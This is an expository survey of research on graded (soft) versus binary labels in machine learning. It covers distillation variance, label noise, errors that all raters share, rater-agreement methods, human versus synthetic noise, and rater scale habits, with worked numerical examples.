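The clearest evidence that the content of a grade matters comes from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) explain its success with a version of the variance argument. Training minimises the average loss on a sample of labelled items, which is an estimate of the average loss on all items. With binary labels, this estimate varies because the sample might contain unusual items and because each item might have received an unlikely label. A teacher that supplies the true probabilities removes the second source of variation. Menon and colleagues prove that this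 either lowers the variance of the estimate or leaves it unchanged. It is unchanged if the labels were never in doubt, or if the model's loss is the same for every label an item could get.

Suppose half the answers in a dataset have a 90% chance of being correct and the other half 10%, and someone wants to estimate the error rate of a model that calls every answer correct. The variance per answer is 0.25 with one binary label per answer, 0.17 with grades that have a random error of 0.1, and 0.16 with the true probabilities. Grades therefore reduce the variance, but by far less than 21 to 1, because they don't remove the variation that comes from which answers happen to be in the sample.

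Menon and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data whose true probabilities they knew. They trained a linear classifier on between five and 500 items, using either binary labels or the true probabilities, and repeated each comparison 100 times. Training on the probabilities gave noticeably better accuracy when there were few items. Binary labels closed much of the gap as the sample grew, as one would expect if graded labels mainly reduce the number of items needed.

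Real teachers are imperfect, so Menon and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the student's training loss can be from the true average loss. In simplified form, for *N* training items:

expected squared error ≤ (variance of the loss under the teacher's labels)/*N* + (constant × average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. A teacher with good probabilities is therefore more useful than one that is only accurate. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities without changing which class was most likely, and students learned best from the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, accuracy kept improving with teacher depth, but the teachers' probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

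*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that a less variable training loss doesn't by itself explain a more accurate student. Menon and colleagues connect the two through an upper limit on the student's loss, but lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Morad and colleagues fill in part of the gap by following the training process. With two classes, each label adjusts the model's score in proportion to the difference between the label and the predicted probability. Once a model has correctly arrived at 0.7, that difference is still 0.3 for a binary label of 1 and −0.7 for a label of 0. The average squared difference is 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a grade with a random error of 0.1. This is the same 21 to 1 ratio as before, so a model trained on binary labels keeps fluctuating around the right answer much more than one trained on good grades.

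Their proof assumes that the teacher's errors average out to zero, that the student can represent the true probabilities, and that the loss has a convenient shape, which a real network's may not have. If the errors vary too much, grades become worse than binary labels. Experiments on CIFAR-100 support the general idea. Morad and colleagues replaced ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which average the predictions of many versions of a network and usually give better probabilities. In one teacher-student pairing, the teacher's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, but the student's rose by 4.3. With another type of Bayesian teacher in the same pairing, the teacher was 0.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but its student was 3.2 points more accurate than the ordinary teacher's student.

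If a teacher's answers vary from one run to the next, averaging them helps too. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, averaging *k* answers per item shrinks the noise in the labels, and the resulting variation between students, in proportion to 1/*k*. This works like collecting more votes, but it doesn't remove errors that the teacher makes on every run.

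Distillation can also pass on memorised errors, since a teacher trained on flipped labels may reproduce them. Lukasik and colleagues trained teachers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Smoothing the teacher's training labels raised the student's accuracy from 80% to 87% in one case, but by only about one point or less on CIFAR-100.

### A set of distributions instead of one

A soft label can itself be too precise. Changing a doubtful "dog" to 70% dog and 30% cat commits the model to a particular split that may be wrong. Lienen and Hüllermeier propose data ambiguation, which replaces the label with a whole set of acceptable distributions. The method uses the network's own predictions during training:

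1. The class on the original label always counts as fully plausible.
2. Any other class also becomes fully plausible if the network gives it a probability above a threshold.
3. All the remaining classes together may receive at most a small probability α.
4. If the network's prediction satisfies these limits, the loss is zero. If not, training moves the prediction towards the nearest distribution that does.

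Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network gives 70% to cat, 20% to dog and 10% to deer. With a threshold of 60% and α = 0.05, both cat and dog are fully plausible, and only deer's probability is too high. The target becomes about 74% cat, 21% dog and 5% deer, so the wrong label no longer pushes the network to predict "dog". The original label stays plausible in case the network is wrong. With only two classes, making both fully plausible allows any prediction, so the method effectively ignores the suspicious item.

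On CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted, data ambiguation reached 86% accuracy, against 55% for ordinary training. With three quarters corrupted, it averaged 48% against 30%, but its results varied widely between runs. It also did well on human mistakes, reaching 83% against 65% on the least accurate human-labelled version of CIFAR-10. Two other methods, which are more complex and keep extra parameters to track the errors on individual items, often did better.

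The method depends on the early stage of training, when correct labels outnumber errors on similar items and the network can detect a label that doesn't fit. If annotators mislabel all the similar photographs in the same way, the network will learn the wrong label and no alternative label will pass the threshold.

### Conditions for the advantage

The case for grades depends on their errors being independent between similar items. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each grade has a variance of 0.01, the average of *n* grades has a variance of 0.005 + 0.005/*n*, which never falls below 0.005. The average of independent votes on an item with a true probability of 0.7 has a lower variance than this once there are more than 41 labels.

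Grades must also be correct on average. Suppose that raters grade every such item 0.1 too high, on top of their random error. The expected squared error of the average grade is then 0.01 + 0.01/*n*, against 0.21/*n* for votes, so unbiased votes are more accurate from the 21st label on. This is a small example of the second term in Menon and colleagues' limit. The comparison assumes that the votes are unbiased, but an error that all raters share may well affect both grades and votes.

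Finally, labelled data must be scarce relative to the noise and to the network's capacity to memorise. Even then, raters might do better to spend the extra time a grade takes voting on new items. In the example with equal numbers of 90% and 10% answers, one grade is worth about one and a half votes on different answers (0.25/0.17) for estimating the error rate. If a careful grade takes twice as long as a vote, voting is the better use of time for that estimate, even though each grade gives far more information about its own item.

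## Errors that all raters share

When all raters make the same mistake, extra labels repeat it, whether the labels are binary or graded. A shared bias makes every grade somewhat wrong, but it flips some binary labels and leaves many others unchanged.

### Which errors shrink as raters are added

The grade that rater *j* gives to item *i* can be written as a sum of four parts:

grade = true value (*t*ᵢ) + shared bias (*s*ᵢ) + the rater's own bias (*b*ⱼ) + random error (*e*ᵢⱼ)

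The rater's own bias is a lasting tendency to grade higher or lower than other raters. It averages zero across all raters, because any part they have in common counts as shared bias. The random error changes each time a rater answers. If *n* raters each grade the item *m* times, the expected squared error of the average grade is

*s*² + (variance of *b*)/*n* + (variance of *e*)/(*nm*)

Take the grades from the last section, which varied around the true value with a variance of 0.01. Suppose that 0.006 of this comes from the raters' own biases and 0.004 from random error, and that all raters also grade 0.1 too low:

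| Grades collected | Shared bias | Own bias | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0200 |
| One rater, ten times | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.0164 |
| Ten raters, once each | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0110 |
| 100 raters, once each | 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | 0.0101 |

Asking the same rater again reduces only the random error. Adding raters also reduces the error from their individual biases, but neither method changes the shared bias, which stays at 0.01.

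Whether a model learns a shared bias depends on how the bias varies between items. If all raters misread one blurred photograph but label similar photographs correctly, the mistake affects the model much like a random error, and pooling similar items can remove it. But if raters accept every wrong answer that names a country's largest city, or prefer longer answers regardless of content, the bias follows a feature the model can detect, and more items only help the model learn the bias more exactly.

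### The same floor for votes and grades

In the last section, unbiased votes overtook biased grades from the 21st label on, because a bias of 0.1 keeps the grades' expected squared error above 0.01. But a mistaken belief will usually affect votes too. If it lowers the share of raters who would vote "correct" from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected squared error of the vote share is 0.24/*n* + 0.01:

| Labels per item | Biased grades | Unbiased votes | Biased votes |
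|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 0.0220 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0021 | 0.0124 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

When both formats have the same bias, grades are better at every sample size, but their advantage almost disappears as the number of labels grows. Unbiased votes are a realistic alternative mainly when grading itself causes the bias, for example when raters avoid the top of the scale.

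### Rounding can hide a bias or enlarge it

Those figures measure how far the average is from the true value. If a developer only needs to know whether an answer is more likely correct than not, what matters is which side of 0.5 the average falls on. Suppose raters share a bias of −0.2 and the developer rounds their average grade to a binary label:

| True value | Biased grade | Binary label | Right side of 0.5? |
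|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | correct | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | incorrect | no |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | incorrect | yes |

Rounding gives the first and last items the correct binary label despite the bias. For the middle item, the grade and the binary label are both on the wrong side of 0.5, but the grade of 0.4 still records some uncertainty, which the binary label loses. The bias flips the label only for items with true values between 0.5 and 0.7. These make up a fifth of the data if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and far less if most answers are clearly right or wrong.

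The comparison changes again when a model pools similar items. Suppose a model can't tell ten answers apart and must give them all the same verdict. In both of these groups the true average is above 0.5, so the right verdict is "correct":

| Ten answers | True average | Average biased grade | Binary labels "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9, six at 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 40% |
| Six at 0.75, four at 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 60% |

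Grades give the right verdict in the first group, and binary labels in the second. With this bias, grades give the wrong verdict whenever the true average is between 0.5 and 0.7, and binary labels do so whenever most of the items are below 0.7. The less harmful format therefore depends on the data.

Grades do have a clear advantage if someone later discovers the bias. Adding 0.2 to every grade restores the true values. The rounded labels can't be repaired this way, because the items with true values of 0.6 and 0.3 both became "incorrect".

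### Error rates that differ between items

A bias can affect many raters but not all of them, as when 70% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is instance-dependent noise, because the error rate differs from one question to the next. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018) analysed how much of this noise a classifier can tolerate. They first circulated the work in 2016 as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*.

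Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that item *x* is correct. If raters turn a true "correct" into "incorrect" with probability ρ₁(*x*) and make the opposite mistake with probability ρ₀(*x*), the probability of observing the label "correct" is

*p*′(*x*) = (1 − ρ₁(*x*))*p*(*x*) + ρ₀(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))

This is the formula for unequal flips from the last section, except that the rates depend on the item. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the best classifier stays the same if each item's two rates are equal to each other and below one half. As with uniform flips, such errors move each probability towards one half but never across it. If every item has a definite right answer, the two rates can differ, as long as fewer than half the raters get each item wrong.

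With enough labels, the model chooses the wrong class for a type of question only if more than half of raters make the same mistake on it. A mistake made by 55% of raters reverses the model's choice on every such question, while one made by 45% doesn't change it. When the share is close to 50%, this may take a great many labels.

This protection applies only to decisions made at a threshold of one half. Errors that vary by item can still distort the probabilities and rankings for which developers use graded labels. Suppose answer A has a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 40%, and answer B has a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate of 10%. The observed probabilities are 0.58 for A and 0.66 for B, so both stay above one half but their order reverses. If the error rate were the same for all items, a developer could convert any other threshold to its equivalent for noisy labels,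 but no single conversion works when the rate varies. The order is preserved if errors become rarer as items become clearer, which is plausible when raters err because an item is difficult, but not when they share a popular misconception.

### When a classifier can learn from biased soft labels

With more than two classes, a soft label can preserve the right answer in second place. If a rater takes a truck for a car and answers 50% automobile, 30% truck and 15% ship, a binary label would keep only "automobile". Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, studied how wrong such labels can be before a classifier stops learning the true classes. They look only at the *k* highest-ranked classes in each soft label and define two indicators:

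- The unreliability degree, Δ, is the probability that the true class is not among the top *k*.
- The ambiguity degree, γ, is the highest probability with which any particular wrong class appears among the top *k*.

Their first condition comes from comparing how often each class appears. The true class is among the top *k* with probability 1 − Δ. A wrong class can appear alongside it with probability up to γ and, in the worst case, appears every time the true class is missing. Its total is therefore at most γ(1 − Δ) + Δ. The true class stays ahead if

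1 − Δ > γ(1 − Δ) + Δ, or equivalently γ < 1 − Δ/(1 − Δ)

If the true class is missing from 10% of the labels, γ can be as high as 0.89. The limit falls to 0.57 at 30%, and at 50% the condition can't hold. A second theorem covers finite training sets and requires only Δ + γ < 1. However, when Δ is below one half and the target error is small, its formula for the number of items needed involves the logarithm of a negative number, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee.

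To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained teacher models to produce soft labels whose top class was right less than 30% of the time. They penalised the teacher for ranking the true class first, penalised it again for dropping the true class from the top four, and pulled it towards three randomly chosen wrong classes. Students that learned from these labels still performed adequately, in Yuan and colleagues' judgement. In another experiment, the students received lists of candidate classes with chosen values of Δ and γ. Training on the true labels of CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 95.3%, and the candidate lists gave the following:

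| Δ | γ | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78.0% |

The case in the last row violates both conditions, but the student still learned a good deal, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The students also replaced their training labels with their own updated predictions during training, so soft labels don't account for all of the learning.

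These results are weaker evidence about human bias than the title suggests. Yuan and colleagues used the true labels to keep the right class near the top of the teachers' outputs, and they chose its competitors at random, so the wrong classes tended to cancel out. Raters with a shared bias repeatedly favour the same wrong class. If "automobile" is among the top two for every truck of a certain shape, γ is 1 and neither condition can hold. With only two classes, *k* must be 1, since otherwise every label contains both classes. A single type of question that everyone gets wrong then raises γ to 1. The theory therefore offers no guarantee against shared bias in correct-or-incorrect judgements.

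### Two worlds with the same labels

An algorithm cannot detect and subtract a bias that all raters share without information beyond the labels. Suppose answers of a certain kind have a true value of 0.8 and all raters grade them 0.2 too low. Now suppose instead that the true value is 0.6 and the raters have no shared bias. If the raters' individual biases and random errors are the same in both cases, the labels will have the same distribution.

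Any given set of grades is as likely in the first world as in the second. An algorithm given the same grades produces the same model in both worlds, so the model must be wrong in at least one of them, however many raters and items there are. Statisticians call a quantity like this bias unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind can determine it.

Votes have the same problem. If 70% of raters accept an answer, either the answer is right and 30% of raters are mistaken, or it is wrong and 70% are. When answers aren't simply right or wrong, the formula above allows many explanations for the same vote share. A 60% share could come from a true probability of 0.6 with no errors, from 0.7 with a quarter of all labels flipped, or from 0.8 with raters rejecting a quarter of the right answers.

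Asking raters how confident they are doesn't settle whether they share an error, because they may hesitate as much over a difficult question they get right as over one they get wrong. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs either an assumption about how the raters behave or some answers from a source outside the rater pool.

### What rater agreement can recover

The best-known method for correcting raters without an answer key relies on such an assumption. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, and it works as follows:

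1. Use the vote shares as provisional class probabilities for each item.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these probabilities to estimate the rater's labelling matrix.
3. Recalculate the class probabilities, taking account of how informative each rater's answers are.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

This method produces a soft label for each item and an error pattern for each rater. It corrects for the part of the four-part sum that comes from the rater's own bias. If a rater accepts nearly everything, that rater's "correct" labels get little weight. Even a rater who is usually wrong can be useful, because the method can use the estimated error pattern to reverse that rater's answers.

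The basic model assumes that raters err independently given the true class, and a shared misconception breaks this assumption. Suppose seven of ten raters wrongly accept "Sydney". With an assumed accuracy of 80% for every rater and equal prior odds for the two classes, the odds in favour of "correct" are (0.8/0.2)⁷⁻³, or 256 to 1. The resulting soft label, 0.996, is further from the truth than the plain vote share of 0.7.

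Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, make the same assumption to estimate error rates from how often raters agree. In one version, they also assume that all raters have the same symmetric labelling matrix and that the class frequencies are known. For two equally common classes, raters with accuracy *a* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

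*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which gives *a* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1))

Agreement of 82% therefore implies an accuracy of 90%. Now suppose that every rater mislabels the same fifth of the items, split evenly between the classes, and that raters make independent errors on 10% of the rest. Agreement rises to about 86%, because raters always agree on the items they all mislabel. The formula then gives an error rate of 8%, but 28% of the labels are wrong.

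Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score that corrects for chance agreement, would rise from 0.64 to 0.71 in this example. A researcher who used kappa to judge quality would prefer the worse dataset. AI judges can also make correlated errors.

### Human errors against synthetic ones

If real errors behaved like random flips, a model trained on either should do equally well at the same error rate. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested this by paying 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, with three workers labeling each photograph. The dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions of the labels, including one worker's label per image, the majority label, and a "worst" set that picks a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one.

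For comparison, the researchers created synthetic errors that matched the human labelling matrix, so that, for example, trucks became automobiles equally often in both versions. The synthetic errors fell on random trucks, while the human ones fell on the trucks that workers found confusing. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on plain binary labels and on smoothed ones:

| Training labels | Wrong | Binary, human errors | Binary, synthetic errors | Smoothed, human errors | Smoothed, synthetic errors |
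|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 82.8% | 86.7% |

A network trained on the original clean labels reached 92.9%. With binary labels, wrong majority labels lowered this score by 5.2 points when people had made the errors, but the same number of synthetic errors lowered it by only 0.8.

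Wei, Zhu and colleagues divided each true class into five clusters of images with similar features and compared the labelling errors in each. Human error patterns differed between clusters far more than chance would explain, while synthetic error patterns were nearly identical. The network also memorised human errors more easily than synthetic ones. The researchers attribute this to people mislabelling images whose features partly support the wrong label.

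Smoothing recovered four to five points of accuracy under human errors and almost nothing under synthetic ones. This is surprising if smoothing is mainly a remedy for random errors, and it conflicts with Lienen and Hüllermeier's finding that smoothing helped little with human mistakes. Smoothing also raised accuracy on clean labels, to 94.8%, so part of the gain probably has nothing to do with errors. Even with smoothing, the network was four points less accurate when trained on the human "worst" labels than on the synthetic ones.

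Some methods designed for noisy labels performed almost as well with human errors as with synthetic ones. DivideMix, which discards suspicious labels and uses two networks to replace them, reached 92.6% accuracy on the human "worst" set and 93.6% on its synthetic counterpart. ELR, which trains a network to stay close to its early predictions, did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones. Much of the human error in CIFAR-10N could therefore be corrected using the images and the remaining labels.

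One reason may be that complete agreement on a wrong answer was rare. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, and all three were right on 59.79%, which leaves about 0.5% where they all chose the same wrong class. This is an estimate because the figures for one of the ten batches don't quite add up. CIFAR-10N therefore mainly tests errors that depend on the item, with few cases of fully shared bias. Its main comparison also used single labels, not the three workers' vote shares, so it can't show whether graded labels from the same people would have helped.

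Stronger shared errors appear in CIFAR-100N, the companion dataset with 100 classes and one worker per image. Pine trees, shrews and streetcars each had a wrong class that workers chose more often than the right one. If other workers have the same tendencies, more votes would confirm these mistakes. Some of these labels are not plainly wrong. For example, the official label for photographs of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", and workers often chose "man". The gap between human and synthetic errors was much smaller on this dataset, where standard training reached 55.5% accuracy with human errors and 56.7% with synthetic ones.

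Later work on text also suggests, like CIFAR-10N, that real labelling errors do more harm than simulated ones. In *NoiseBench* (2024), models learned to find names of people, places and organisations from text with either real or simulated errors. They scored about 2.5 points higher on average with simulated errors, which often had little effect when they were few. *AlleNoise* (2024) reports that established methods for noisy labels worked very well on synthetic errors in a large text-classification dataset but failed on the real errors, which domain experts had identified.

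*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) argues instead that real errors lie nearer the boundary between classes than synthetic ones, so a network that fits them moves the boundary only slightly and loses less accuracy. This is plausible for a single error, but many errors on similar items can move the boundary in the same direction. The argument also rests on comparisons between different datasets, where methods had less room to improve on real noise. The CIFAR-10N experiment is better evidence about how harmful real errors are, because it keeps the images and the error rates by class the same.

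Researchers now try to create more realistic labeling errors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) proposes placing errors in clusters of similar items. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degrade the items and have a pool of classifiers label them. Lowering the contrast of a photograph of a dog, for example, removes the fur and snout and leaves a silhouette that resembles a black cat. The classifiers' average output becomes a soft label. An optional filter keeps only items that every classifier got right before the change, so any new error must come from the degradation.

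Islam and colleagues tested 90 combinations of dataset, type of degradation and severity. Two popular methods, DivideMix and Co-Teaching, failed in ways that they did not when fallible raters produced a comparable number of errors. DivideMix had been one of the best methods on CIFAR-10N, so a good result on that dataset doesn't guarantee a good one when the errors have a different structure.

### Expert labels for a random sample

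Obtaining some labels from outside the pool is the one option that the two-worlds argument leaves open. Chew and Williams (2026) show in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* how a small number of expert decisions can correct a larger set of biased human labels. They warn that a majority vote of the ordinary raters would inherit those raters' bias.

The first part of their method uses the raters' labels and other information to predict what an expert would decide. The researcher then sends a random subset of the items to experts and corrects the prediction:

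corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction)/ρ

Here ρ is the probability that an expert reviewed the item. Items that no expert reviewed keep their original prediction. Suppose the prediction for a group of answers is 0.6, experts would accept 70% of them, and each answer has a 0.25 chance of review. The average correction on reviewed answers is (0.7 − 0.6)/0.25 = 0.4. Since only a quarter of the answers receive it, the group average rises by 0.1 to the correct 0.7. A second correction of the same form extends the result to items that have only an automated score.

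The correction works even if raters copy one another or all have the same misconception, because it depends only on the known probability of review and on the experts being right. The raters' labels still help by making the prediction more precise. In Chew and Williams' experiments, when the raters' labels contained useful information, typical errors in the final estimates were 10–17% smaller than with expert labels alone.

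Many teams save money by sending only disputed items to an expert, but then nobody checks the answers on which all raters agree. Chew and Williams allow disputed items a higher chance of review but require some chance for every item, including unanimous ones. Their method corrects averages and statistical relationships, but it doesn't make each individual training label reliable or remove any bias that the experts share with the raters.

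## Errors in how raters use a scale

A rater can understand an item perfectly and still give it a misleading grade, because people use scales differently. A yes/no question reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Four habits and five answers

Severe raters habitually grade too low, and lenient ones too high. Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, while others prefer them. Suppose five answers have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A severe rater subtracts 0.25 from each value, and a lenient one adds 0.25. A rater who avoids the ends halves each value's distance from 0.5, and one who prefers them doubles it. No grade can go below 0 or above 1.

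| Rater | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Average error | Wrong after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Avoids the ends | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Prefers the ends | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Rounding grades to binary labels removes the effect of habits in using the ends of the scale, because these habits never move a grade across 0.5. Severity and leniency can still change the rounded label. They also affect the answers of raters who only say yes or no, because a severe rater wants more evidence before saying yes.

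If the grades are probabilities, all four habits are forms of miscalibration, and a researcher can detect them by checking how often the rater is right. A mark such as 4 out of 5 for style has no outcome to check it against, so the researcher can only compare raters with each other.

### How much raters differ

Some of the best measurements of leniency and severity come from medical exams, where severe examiners are called hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates in a British exam for physicians. Two examiners marked each candidate on each of seven tasks, which made it possible to compare examiners who had watched the same performance.

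Differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variability in that exam, according to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*. The same article cites a test of communication skills in which severity accounted for 44% of the variance and students' ability for 10.3%, so the standard deviation for examiners was about twice that for students. Severity also had a large effect on pass/fail results in an earlier version of the physicians' exam, which the article describes. In the group that one hawk helped to examine, 46.3% of candidates passed, against 66.0% of the others.

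Experts also differ in how they use the ends of a scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, even though they could consult reference paintings for the score levels as they rated. Three panels judged different sets of paintings, which may explain part of the spread.

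When raters grade several qualities of the same item, their general impression of it can affect every grade and make the grades too similar. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes this halo effect. Five grades for one item may then contain little more information than a single grade.

A scale can also have more levels than raters can use. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions, mostly with five possible responses. On a working scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. The corpus's creators found that raters didn't use the five responses to the genocide question this way, so the creators reduced the responses to two. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a version of the data in which five of the ten questions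 are binary because merging responses made the scale work better, which suggests that the extra levels on those questions added more confusion than information.

Some inconsistent grades have causes other than how a rater uses the scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where the same annotator gave identical chatbot responses different scores. It classes 57% of these inconsistencies as "non-attitudes", where the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference, and 32% as preferences that depended on which of several legitimate considerations the annotator had in mind. Only 9% looked like confusion about the task. However, this method can't detect consistent severity, because a rater who is always severe gives the same low score both times.

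### Training on miscalibrated grades

De Vries and Thierens, whose 2024 preprint appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025, tested how these habits affect trained classifiers. They took four types of miscalibration from the psychology literature and simulated them all with one formula:

stated probability = *p* + (β/ε) × sin(επ*p*)

Here *p* is the true probability and β is the strength of the error. Setting ε to 1 moves every probability in the same direction, while setting it to 2 moves probabilities towards the middle or away from it. The sign of β determines which way they move. At a strength of 0.3, a true probability of 0.7 changes as follows:

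| Type | Corresponding habit | β | ε | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underprediction | Severity | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Overprediction | Leniency | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Underextremity | Avoiding the ends | 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 − 0.15 × 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Overextremity | Preferring the ends | −0.3 | 2 | 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.95 | 0.84 |

With two classes, only underprediction changes which one is more likely.

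Testing the effect on a classifier requires data with known true probabilities, which de Vries and Thierens built from 17 public datasets on subjects such as credit, wine and diabetes:

1. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on each dataset and treated its predicted classes as the truth.
2. They hid some of the features, filled them in 1,000 times with plausible values, and ran the forest on every version. The share of predictions for each class became the item's soft label. Hiding different numbers of features produced a version with low uncertainty and one with high uncertainty.
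3. They distorted the soft labels with one of six types of noise, at strengths from 0 to 0.3. Besides the four types of miscalibration, they used noise completely at random and noise at random.
4. They trained classifiers either on the distorted soft labels or on binary labels made by taking the most probable class. They repeated this for 250 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

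De Vries and Thierens used logistic regression, support vector machines, naive Bayes and decision trees, and tested both single classifiers and ensembles. Most classifiers are designed for binary labels, so one method copies each item once per class and weights each copy. An item labelled [0.7, 0.3] becomes a "correct" item with a weight of 0.7 and an "incorrect" one with a weight of 0.3. Other methods draw binary labels at random according to the probabilities.

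The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve. With two classes, this is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive item than to a random negative one. Without noise, the best soft-label ensemble was significantly better than the best binary-label ensemble for three of the four classifiers. For the fourth, naive Bayes, the two ensembles were about equal. The choice of method mattered, since a single support vector machine trained on weighted copies did worse than one trained on binary labels.

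Soft-label ensembles also had the best AUC under all four types of miscalibration, at both levels of uncertainty. Weak miscalibration often improved the binary methods while the soft ones failed to improve or got worse, but the soft-label ensembles stayed ahead. When De Vries and Thierens measured how close the predictions came to the true probabilities, soft-label ensembles were best in the high-uncertainty data, but neither format was clearly ahead in the low-uncertainty data.

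Soft-label methods started with a higher AUC than binary-label methods, but random noise reduced it more, the reverse of what Thiel and colleagues found with their fruit pictures. Soft-label ensembles stayed ahead when uncertainty was high, but when it was low, binary-label ensembles did as well or slightly better at high noise levels.

This doesn't refute the older claim, because the random noise was much milder for binary labels than its nominal strength suggests. De Vries and Thierens pull each soft label towards the middle, scale the move by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and then take the top class. With two classes and equal error rates, noise of strength 0.3 changes the top class only when the random number is above 1.67, which happens about 9% of the time. Ordinary label flips of the same strength would change it 30% of the time.

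The same random multiplier makes the miscalibration less systematic than the formula implies. If each item gets its own random number, underprediction at full strength changes the class of a two-class item at 0.7 about 64% of the time, and underextremity does so about 21% of the time.

De Vries and Thierens also apply the formula to whichever class is most probable. A severe rater would underrate only "correct", but their simulated underpredictor also underrates "incorrect" when that is the likelier class. The simulation is therefore closer to a rater who doubts their own judgement than to a severe one. No dataset mixed raters with different habits, as a crowd-labelled dataset probably would. De Vries and Thierens warn that noise strengths are not comparable between noise types, so the results can't show whether miscalibration is less harmful than random error.

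### Random error at the end of a scale

In a simpler simulation, de Vries and Thierens drew between four and 10,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, and estimated the centre of one cluster. With binary labels, they averaged the points in that class. With soft labels, they averaged all the points, each weighted by its probability of belonging to that class. Over 100,000 repeats, accurate soft labels gave a better estimate at every sample size, especially when there were few points or one class was rare.

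In a test that added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the binary labels clean, soft labels still did better in small samples, but binary labels overtook them as the sample grew. In samples of more than about 50 points, binary labels had a larger advantage when the classes were less balanced.

Near the end of a scale, random error acts like systematic error. De Vries and Thierens drew errors that averaged zero, but they then set any label below 0 to 0 and any label above 1 to 1. If the true probability is 0.01, an error can raise the label by any likely amount but lower it by at most 0.01, so the average label becomes about 0.045. When one class is rare, many points from the common class therefore get several times too much weight in the estimate for the rare one. This probably explains why soft labels fell behind instead of merely losing their lead.

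### Doctors' confidence in a diagnosis

De Vries and Thierens also used real grades from medical experts who had reviewed health records to judge whether hospital patients had urinary tract infections. Each expert answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 5 to 10, which the researchers divided by ten to get a probability. They trained on between 5% and 80% of 717 cases and repeated each test 1,000 times.

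With three of the four classifiers, the best soft-label ensembles predicted the experts' yes/no answers as well as the best binary-label ensembles. Most soft-label methods came much closer to the experts' stated confidence. Since nobody knew the true diagnoses, the experiment can't show whether that confidence was justified. Soft labels had no clear advantage with few cases, possibly because even 5% of the data was enough to separate the classes fairly well. The experts had discussed every case they rated 6 or below for confidence until they reached a consensus, so the final labels understate the doubt in the most uncertain cases.

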